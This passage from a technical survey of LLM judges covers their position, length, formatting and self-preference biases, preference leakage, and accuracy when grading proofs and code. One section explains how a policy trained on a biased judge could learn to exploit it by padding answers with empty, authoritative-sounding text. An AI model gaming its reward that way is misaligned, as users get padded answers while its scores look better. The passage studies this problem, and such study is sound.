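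Showing each pair once in random order requires no extra judgments. Individual verdicts remain biased, but neither side gains on average, which is often enough for a leaderboard. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used random order when judges ranked five answers at a time. The judges ranked an answer first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on its position, compared with the 20% expected without position bias.

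Researchers have also tried to make the judge itself more consistent. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency on near-identical answers from 65.0% to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues decided against using the examples because they quadrupled the cost and might introduce new biases. Some developers now train judges by rewarding them for giving the correct verdict in both orders.

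Scoring one answer at a time avoids the problem of answer order, but the prompt still has to list the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests whether that order affects the judge by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

### Making an answer longer without making it better

To test for verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the new version before the original, so a list of five items became ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). The repetition was blatant, so GPT-4's good result doesn't rule out a preference for subtler padding.

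The bias matters for leaderboards because a developer can raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, had this problem. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version that fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{new model preferred}) = \sigma(\theta + \phi\,\ell + \delta_x)$$

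where $\theta$ is the new model's general lead, $\ell$ is the scaled difference in length, $\phi$ is the effect of length on the judge, and $\delta_x$ allows the lead to vary with the instruction $x$. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction with $\ell$ set to 0. Suppose $\theta = 0.2$, $\phi = 0.5$ and the new model's answers typically have $\ell = 0.8$. Ignoring $\delta_x$, the raw win rate is $\sigma(0.6)$, or 65%, and the corrected rate is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

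The correction needs no new verdicts, so it takes almost no extra computation. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a benchmark of needlessly long answers, the correction makes the win rate harder to manipulate and brings the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes. But the regression doesn't show why longer answers win. If they contain more useful information, $\phi$ includes some credit they deserve, and the correction removes that too. The same paper describes a study arguing that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. That study's alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length.

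### Five judges, two opposite results

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict. The correlation was at most about 0.01 for all 21 judges. Soumik tested five of the same models on 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should rate these pairs as ties. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

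| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

A correlation doesn't hold quality fixed. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the longer answer is better but only 70% of the time when the shorter one is. If the longer answer is better on half the pairs, the judge picks it 60% of the time, and the bias shows. If the longer answer is better on only a third of the pairs, the judge picks it on

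$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.3 = 50\%$$

of them, and the correlation disappears while the bias stays the same. The reverse can also happen, with an unbiased judge appearing to favor length because longer answers really are better. The same problem affects the finding in *Democratic Preference Alignment* that longer answers won 53.7% of comparisons. Norman and colleagues themselves caution that their result doesn't mean verbosity bias is solved.

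Soumik's design comes closer to isolating length, but it assumes the expansions add nothing of value, and some readers might find them helpful. The sample is also small, and Claude's apparent preference for brevity is a net difference of six pairs. As a check, the study included 25 pairs in which one answer was cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they do favor a longer answer when it contains more.

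When padding is more obvious, newer judges penalize it rather than reward it. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, one clearer than the other, and added redundant sentences to one of them. Padding the clearer answer reduced the median accuracy of the 2026 judges from 97% to 85%. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the less clear answer was padded. It is debatable whether the newer judges were wrong, since padding can make a clear answer less clear.

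*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. The researchers built answers from true and false statements, so they knew each answer's quality, then added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to some. Several judges, including Llama, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini models, favored the longer versions, but plain filler made an answer less likely to be chosen. These judges seem to reward text that looks informative rather than length itself. A test that pads answers with obvious repetition could therefore miss the kind of verbosity that sways them.

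### Formatting, tone and popularity

In Soumik's tests, formatting mattered more than length. When judges compared the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points, four of the five strongly preferred Markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. GPT-4o scored +0.10. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only partly, reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49. Converting every answer to the same format before judging would remove the difference, but it would also hide formatting that helps the reader.

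Lukassen and colleagues found that when GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. The drop isn't all bias, because an angry solution to an arithmetic problem is arguably a worse answer, and the rewriting may also have made it less clear. Adding invented citations to the better answer reduced accuracy from 67% to 31%. It may also have been right to mark an answer down for invented citations, and the study didn't test real ones.

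The effect of a claim that most people prefer the worse answer is easier to interpret, because the claim changes neither answer. It changed only 1 to 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for the 2026 judges. But it changed 27 per 100 for Clef, a typed decision model that Cloudflare built on Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. Some step in turning the language model into a faster judge apparently made it easier to sway.

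### Do people share these biases?

Zheng and colleagues point out that people are also sensitive to order. Lukassen and colleagues cite one study in which language models favored longer answers more than people did, and another in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and models. In Soumik's check on 30 pairs, two people preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. On this limited evidence, the judges share some of people's preferences but show them more strongly.

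A bias that a judge shares with people is hard to detect by comparing their judgments, because making the same mistakes as people raises the judge's agreement rate. Using human labels wouldn't necessarily remove the bias from training either. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training on human labels lengthened summaries about as much as training on AI labels did.

### When a biased label becomes training data

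Position bias does limited damage to training data if the order of the answers is random. The reward model's input doesn't include the order, so it can't learn to reward a position. Suppose a training set has many pairs like the second one in the earlier table, and half get a label of 90% while the other half get 45%. The reward model learns about 67.5%, the same as it would from averaging both orders, but each pair needs only one call to the judge instead of two. Random order is therefore the better choice for a large training set. A fixed order is dangerous because, if the new policy's answers always came first, the reward model would learn to associate any first-place advantage with the new policy's style.

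Unlike answer order, length is a property of the answer itself, so a reward model can learn the judge's preference for it. Suppose every 100 extra words add 0.5 to the log odds that the judge prefers an answer. A reward model that learned this perfectly would score an answer one point higher for 200 words that add nothing, making it a 73% favorite over the original. The policy could then keep adding words until the KL penalty, or some other part of the reward, outweighed the gain. This may partly explain why answers grew so long in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment.

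A judge that penalizes obvious filler may still be an unsafe source of rewards, because policies trained on its verdicts could learn to avoid repetition but add the kind of empty, authoritative-sounding elaboration that several judges favored in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*

Counting only changed verdicts also misses some of the harm. For the typical typed decision model in Lukassen and colleagues' study, a swap, a fake citation, an emotional tone or a claimed majority moved the probability by more than 10 points without changing the winner on 19% to 24% of prompts. Such shifts would not affect an evaluation that records only winners, but they would affect a policy rewarded with the probability itself. Close calls were the easiest to overturn. The cues flipped 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 60% and 3% of those above 90%, excluding tone and citations on the better answer,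 which could flip even confident verdicts. Training involves many close calls, so measuring a bias on easy benchmark pairs may understate its effect in training.

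## Judges that favor their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers more than their quality warrants. Many judges share a bias toward length or headings, but self-preference favors different answers depending on the judge. It is hard to measure because a strong model that picks its own answer over a weak model's is usually right, so how often a judge picks its own answers is a poor measure of bias.

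Zheng and colleagues encountered this problem in 2023. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percentage points higher than people gave it, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25 points higher. But both judges also favored some other models, GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself at all, and the data were limited. A controlled test would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that. They therefore drew no conclusion about whether the bias existed.

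### Comparing judges on the same answers

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, one of which it had written, and measured its choices against people's votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. The difference, 0.52, is GPT-4's bias score, the highest of the eight models they tested.

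An unbiased judge could get nearly the same score. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs and people pick the worse answer by mistake 10% of the time, which roughly fits how often they disagreed with one another on MT-Bench. People then prefer the other answer in 18% of pairs, and half of those votes are mistakes. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with people 99% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer but only 50% when they preferred the other, giving it a bias score of 0.49. The score therefore reflects both self-preference and mistakes in the votes, and it is least reliable for models that usually win.

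A better method is to compare a judge's rating of an answer with other judges' ratings of the same answer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* for four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). With a tie counted as half a win, the Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the other three judges. The Yi judge preferred Yi's answers 50% of the time, compared with 42% for the other three. Both judges therefore favored their own family by about 8 points, even though the Yi judge's 50% looks unbiased on its own. Across the four families, this gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. No judge assessed its own text, so the preference was for other models in the same family. It didn't shrink when human verdicts were added to the analysis for the pairs that had them.

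### Recognition or familiarity?

One explanation is that a judge recognizes its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. They showed each model two summaries and asked which was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning for this task on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The same relationship held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts.

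Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The recognition and preference questions have almost the same format, so a model trained to choose its own summary for one might also choose it for the other. They also put false labels on the summaries. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other set the labels had no clear effect.

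Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges simply favor familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity. For a text made up of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $t_1, \dots, t_n$, written in reply to prompt $x$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model's average uncertainty about the next token was the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model generates text by choosing tokens it assigns high probability.

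Four of the six open models tested favored the lower-perplexity answer more than people did. Whether the judge had written the answer itself made little difference for those four. The perplexity explanation remains untested on GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score, because its perplexities weren't available.

Familiarity can also explain why judges favor models from their own family. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, text from the judge's own family had a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although the researchers don't treat that as proof of causation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) instead found that self-preference was more closely related to recognition and answer length than to perplexity.

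Third, a judge may favor its own answers because it draws on the same information to write and to judge them, even if it doesn't recognize them and their style isn't familiar. If a model has learned that a certain drug is the best treatment, it will recommend that drug and then rank answers that recommend it first. If what it learned is wrong, it makes the same mistake when answering and when judging.

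### Deserved and undeserved preference

Questions with checkable answers show whether a judge is right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct 97% of the time, largely because its answer was seldom the wrong one in the pair. When its answer was wrong, the model still picked it 86% of the time.

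The 86% may reflect poor judgment rather than favoritism, because a model that has just failed a problem is probably a poor judge of that problem and might have accepted anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*

They start from a formula for the total bias. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy at the task, meaning the share of comparisons in which its own answer really is better. Let $d$ be its deserved preference, the average probability it gives its own answer in those cases, and $u$ its undeserved preference, the same average when its own answer is worse. The judge picks itself at a rate of $ad + (1-a)u$, while a perfect judge would do so at a rate of $a$. The difference is

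$$\text{Bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-d)$$

The first part is credit the judge gives itself without earning it, and the second is merit it fails to notice. With an accuracy of 0.6, an undeserved preference of 0.4 and a deserved preference of 0.9,

$$0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.16 - 0.06 = 0.10$$

so the judge picks itself 70% of the time when it should do so 60% of the time.

The total can mislead, because random errors cancel out only when the judge's answers are better in exactly half the comparisons. Suppose a judge has no self-preference but gets 20% of verdicts wrong at random, so that $u$ is 0.2 and $d$ is 0.8. If its answers are better in 30% of comparisons, its measured bias is +0.08, which looks like self-preference. If they are better in 70%, its measured bias is −0.08, which looks like a bias against its own answers.

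Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on undeserved preference and compare it with a control. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, and replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse. Then they ask the judge to compare this answer with the reference. If the judge gives its own answer a 50% chance of being better than the reference and the other model's answer a 40% chance, only the difference of 10 percentage points can count as self-preference.

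They reran the experiments of four earlier papers this way, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues. Six of the results show how widely the judges differed.

| Judge and test | Preference for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
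| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 42.7% | +1.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In about half the tests, a statistically significant self-preference of 1 to 23 points remained. The average somewhat overstates the control's effect, because the control counts as explaining more than 100% of the preference in tests where a judge preferred the other model's bad answer to its own. Capping those tests at 100% would lower the average to roughly 85%.

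The average also weights small and large models equally, although the remainder tends to grow with model size. On factual questions, it was 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter one. Developers usually prefer large judges, so "about 90% of it is noise" is probably too reassuring for them.

The control isn't perfect, because two answers can both lose to a reference without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent results. Some samples are tiny, such as the 20 questions behind the mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B. Most of the judges, including Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-4, date from 2024 or earlier.

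### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still favor their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. Every judge favored its own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was 1.26 when the judges had no list of scoring criteria.

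Claude Opus 5 favored itself by 0.97 positions, which Ansari and colleagues describe as only the fourth-largest effect. That was close to the maximum possible. The other judges already gave its answers an average rank of about 2.0, so ranking itself first every time would have gained it only about one position. Differences in rank are therefore a poor way to compare the best model's bias with a mid-ranked model's.

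A judge that favors its own answers can still score them lower than other judges do. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Its scores were apparently harsh in general.

The study uses the opinion of seven other models as its standard because the physicians' review is incomplete. If GPT-5.6 Sol has accurate information about a treatment that the others lack, it is correct to rank its own answer higher. The study shows that the verdict depends on which model judges, but it can't establish which verdict is correct.

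Pombal and colleagues had a firmer standard because they asked judges whether programs would pass specific tests and compared the verdicts with the real results. Among programs that failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as an unrelated model's. A good programmer's bugs may be harder to spot, so they also sorted the programs into four groups by how hard they were to judge and compared programs within each group. The ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three groups and fell to zero in the easiest. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so its bias affected few of them. One would also expect this bias if the misunderstanding that caused a bug kept GPT-5 from seeing it.

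### Labels that name the author

The judges in these experiments received only the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the prompt also names an author. To keep writing style from affecting the scores, they had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then had the same models score the selections on a 7-point scale.

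Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average, but other judges often scored those selections highly too. The self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. They then added labels, some of them false. Selections labeled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than those labeled as another language model's, regardless of their true source. Six of the judges both raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and lowered the scores of those labeled as someone else's.

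The effect was smaller on full research proposals, at 0.20 points on a 10-point scale for overall quality, but judges scored proposals labeled as their own slightly lower for feasibility. Judges showed no self-preference in the unlabeled test, but that is not evidence of how they judge ordinary answers, which show far more of a model's style than a list of ingredients does.

In Ansari and colleagues' study, by contrast, showing the actual name of the model that wrote each answer slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. One possible reason is that a judge may not recognize its own name, such as "GPT-5.6 Sol", whereas the label "your own" is unmistakable. Names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the label "Claude" raised the scores given by judges from several companies, while "Gemini" lowered them.

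### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a model trained on the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the fine-tuned copies against one another.

Li and colleagues' leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it gets from both teachers. If each student gets 62% from its own teacher and 38% from the rival teacher, the average is 50% and the score is (62 − 50) / 50 = 24%. The pair of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6% with one small model as the student and 27.9% with another. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4% and 21.9%. GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero, perhaps because they rate similar answers highly.

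The judges did no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, so recognition is unlikely to explain the favoritism. The answers did carry traces of the teacher, since a small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. This fits the idea that judges respond to familiar style and formatting without identifying the source.

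How a student learns from its teacher matters a great deal.

| Link between the judge and the training data (GPT-4o and Gemini) | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| Newer model from the judge's family wrote the answers, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same, but the judge is from an older generation | 2.8% |
| Judge supplied only preference labels | 5.2% |

AI feedback thus causes much less leakage than imitation does. This strengthens the objection that using GPT-4 as the judge favored the models trained by imitation in Sharma and colleagues' comparison.

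### Choosing a judge and hiding the author

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different family than any of the models it compares. This removes direct self-preference, but leakage may remain, because most developers don't disclose whose outputs they trained on and it's hard to be sure that two models are unrelated. Li and colleagues found that leakage grew steadily with the share of the training data that came from the judge, with no safe threshold.

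A panel of judges dilutes the bias. If a judge gives its own family a lift of 6.7 points, averaging its verdicts with those of three unrelated judges leaves about 1.7 points. If every model being compared has a judge from its family on the panel, these lifts largely cancel out, but a model without one is at a disadvantage. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Pombal and colleagues found that a five-family panel reduced self-preference without eliminating it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 12 models scored one another's image captions, every model favored its own, and that a weighted combination of judges reduced the bias.

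*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a bias that a panel of judges would not remove, because the judges share it. Language-model judges' ratings of how a model behaved tended to match the model's own description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behavior did not.

Hiding authorship is easy and prevents the label effects that Chae and colleagues found. It does little about the remaining bias, because judges can still favor their own answers based on the text alone. Rewriting every answer in a neutral style addresses the text too, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Paraphrasing roughly halved leakage in one of Li and colleagues' experiments but didn't help in another that used people's votes as the standard. In that experiment, the gap between GPT-4's errors in favor of related models and its errors against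 them rose from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Rewriting can also change an answer's quality, which is what deterred Zheng and colleagues.

Evidence for asking the judge to reason before its verdict is similarly mixed. Chen and colleagues report that long reasoning reduced undeserved self-preference. With Roytburg and colleagues' control in place, reasoning reduced it in some judges but tended to increase it in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from greater reasoning effort when judges checked whether answers followed instructions.

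The most effective method in Li and colleagues' comparison was to measure the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and adjust its scores, which reduced the gap from 17.8 to 7.3 points. For a leaderboard, a sensible start is to use a judge that is unrelated to the models being ranked and isn't told which model wrote each answer. A few hundred human verdicts on close pairs can then show how much bias is left.

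Training needs different precautions. When a policy learns from comparisons between two of its own answers, self-preference can't favor either one because the same model wrote both. But a judge can still favor the answer that is more familiar to it, and a judge related to the policy may keep rewarding the answer that sounds more like their model family. When the answers come from a pool of different models, as in UltraFeedback, the judge's self-preference can directly bias the labels. Developers can prevent the most direct form of this bias by keeping the judge's own answers out of the pool.

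## Judging mathematics, code and reasoning

A judge unrelated to the models it compares can still miss a mistake and pick the wrong answer. Unlike a travel blog, which readers can reasonably disagree about, a proof or program is right or wrong, and one bad step can ruin an otherwise excellent answer. The judge has to find that step, and a fluent wrong answer can mislead it.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran a small test of GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench's mathematics questions. It misjudged 14 of 20 cases, although it could solve such problems when asked directly. Telling it to solve each problem before judging cut the failures to 6, but it often copied mistakes from the answers it was judging. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved each problem in a separate prompt and was shown that solution while judging. Since the model was the same throughout, most of the original failures came from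 reading the answers, not from weak mathematics. The method can't help with problems the judge gets wrong on its own, and it may do harm there, because a wrong reference solution can lead the judge to mark down a correct answer.

### JudgeBench from 2024 to 2026

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a larger test, *JudgeBench*, from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contests, all with checkable answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it answered correctly only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers, style gives the judge little help. The final set has 350 pairs.

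Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. It earned credit for choosing the correct answer twice, or once with a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to write its own answer first. This is somewhat better than Tan and colleagues suggest. They describe it as barely better than random guessing, which they put at 50%, but a judge that flipped a coin on every call would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. Models that reason at length before answering scored higher. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low effort and 80.9% at high effort.

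In 2026, Norman and colleagues reported 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Judge | Both orders, 2024 test | One order, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 80.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | – | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 96.4% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. The 2026 study used a different prompt, showed each pair in only one order and left ties out of the score. It also used 350 pairs. These appear to be the same ones, although the paper lists creative writing among the subjects and JudgeBench doesn't include any. These changes alone raised GPT-4o's score by ten points.

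Scores can be roughly converted because requiring the right verdict in both orders should lower a judge's accuracy by about half its flip rate, as with the tie rule described earlier. For GPT-4o-mini, which flipped on 38.0% of pairs, this gives 48.6%, close to the 50.0% that Tan and colleagues measured. The two leading judges flipped on only about 2% of pairs, so they lose about one point each. Their kappas, 0.84 and 0.88, are also lower than 96% accuracy would produce, probably because they called a few pairs ties. Counting those ties as errors would put both judges a little above 90%. Judges have therefore improved since 2024, but by less than a rise from 57% to 96%.

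The improvement was also measured on questions at the edge of GPT-4o's ability. Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and Claude scored 44.8% on these, down from 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro would presumably also score much lower on pairs made from its own right and wrong answers. Such pairs are the relevant test for a developer whose judge is about as capable as the policy it grades.

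### Checking and solving

Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about as accurate at judging answers as at solving the same questions themselves, even though a judge can see a correct answer and only has to recognize it. GPT-4o got 54.6% right when solving and 56.6% when judging, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.6% and 64.3%.

Those averages combine opposite results for mathematics and code. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 37.5% of the mathematics problems but judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the programming problems but picked the working program in only 64.3% of pairs. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, but all four models tested this way were better at writing programs than at judging them. Finding a bug may require working through inputs that a model never has to consider when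 writing a correct program.

Small reward models did surprisingly well overall. One with 8 billion parameters scored 62.3%, while the general model of the same size and family scored 40.9% as a judge. Part of that gap comes from the scoring rule. A reward model scores each answer separately, so its preference can't change when the answers are reordered, and it would score 50% by guessing. On the coding pairs, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

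### Right answers with faulty proofs

Judges are very good at comparing a final answer with a known one. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to do this for olympiad problems. Text matching would fail because the same correct answer can be written in many ways, such as "all real numbers except −4" or a union of two intervals. The judge agreed with people on 791 of 800 solutions and accepted only one of 275 wrong answers.

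A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on problems where the two models had similar final-answer accuracy. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

### Ranking models by their proofs

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind also built ProofAutoGrader, which grades complete proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines, and marks the proof out of 7, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The researchers compared its marks with those of human experts on 60 problems, half basic and half advanced.

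Across 14 models, the grader's average marks and the experts' had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight-line relationship, so a grader that gave every model one mark more than the experts did would still have a correlation of 1.

Averaging also hides mistakes on individual proofs. If a grader is typically off by 2 marks on one proof and its errors are independent, its average over 30 proofs is off by only

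$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.37$$

marks. And the models were easy to tell apart. On the advanced problems, twelve of the 14 earned less than 25% of the marks, while the best earned 65.7%, and one distant point like that can raise a Pearson correlation considerably. On 170 internal systems from Google DeepMind's own olympiad project, the correlation fell to 0.87, perhaps because those systems were more alike.

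Luong and colleagues also released 1,000 expert-graded proofs and asked models to sort them into four roughly equal groups: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. This time the models had no reference solution or guidelines. The most accurate model, o3, put 54.0% of the proofs in the right group, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ProofAutoGrader, put 44.3% there. Guessing would give about 25%. The researchers attribute the contrast with the high correlations to averaging and to the missing reference material, but the two tests differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which matters more.

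ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct but unconventional proofs. Luong and colleagues used human marks for all their main results on proofs, and they recommend having a person check any individual proof that needs an accurate mark.

### Right-or-wrong verdicts on single proofs

The evidence is more favorable when the judge only has to decide whether a proof is correct. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs by six models. Thirteen people, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' selection, labeled each proof as correct or incorrect. Two people graded roughly 10% of the proofs, and their labels matched 90.4% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, and on 90.8% when it took a majority vote over five attempts.

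If people's errors are independent, the earlier formula for agreement between two labelers implies that each person errs on about 5% of proofs. By the same reasoning, GPT-5's 89.3% agreement implies that it errs on about 6%, which is close to the human rate. But people and models may overlook the same errors, which would make both estimates too low. For most of the project, the graders could also read a list of possible problems written by o4-mini. The researchers found no sign that this made the graders agree with o4-mini more often.

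Weaker judges did badly. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, less than the 64% a judge would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of the test proofs were correct. Training on the human labels raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 70.7% to 83.8%, although its training and test proofs came from the same kinds of competition. Models also had trouble judging their own proofs. In a comparison of proofs by four models, o3 did worst on its own, judging 76.9% of them correctly.

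Giving the judges a reference solution made little difference here. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%. Unlike GPT-4 in the 2023 test, these judges had time to reason, so they may already have worked out what the solution contained.

Comparing proofs may be easier than grading them one at a time, because the judge only has to find the better proof and doesn't have to keep its marks consistent. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and then choose one. A random choice was correct 26% of the time. Using o4-mini's verdicts or marks on individual proofs raised this to 36%, and having it compare the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, raised it to 47%.

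### Partial credit

An incomplete proof can still deserve some marks, and the judge has to decide how many. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark proofs out of 7 in a single step, without a reference solution. On proofs from the competition site MathArena, its marks correlated with human marks at 0.67 but were off by 2.3 points on average. Giving every proof the average mark would have produced an average error of only 1.9 points. The judge was too generous to proofs that deserved 0 to 4 points and much more accurate on those that deserved at least 5, so it could tell nearly complete proofs from poor ones but could not tell how poor a proof was.

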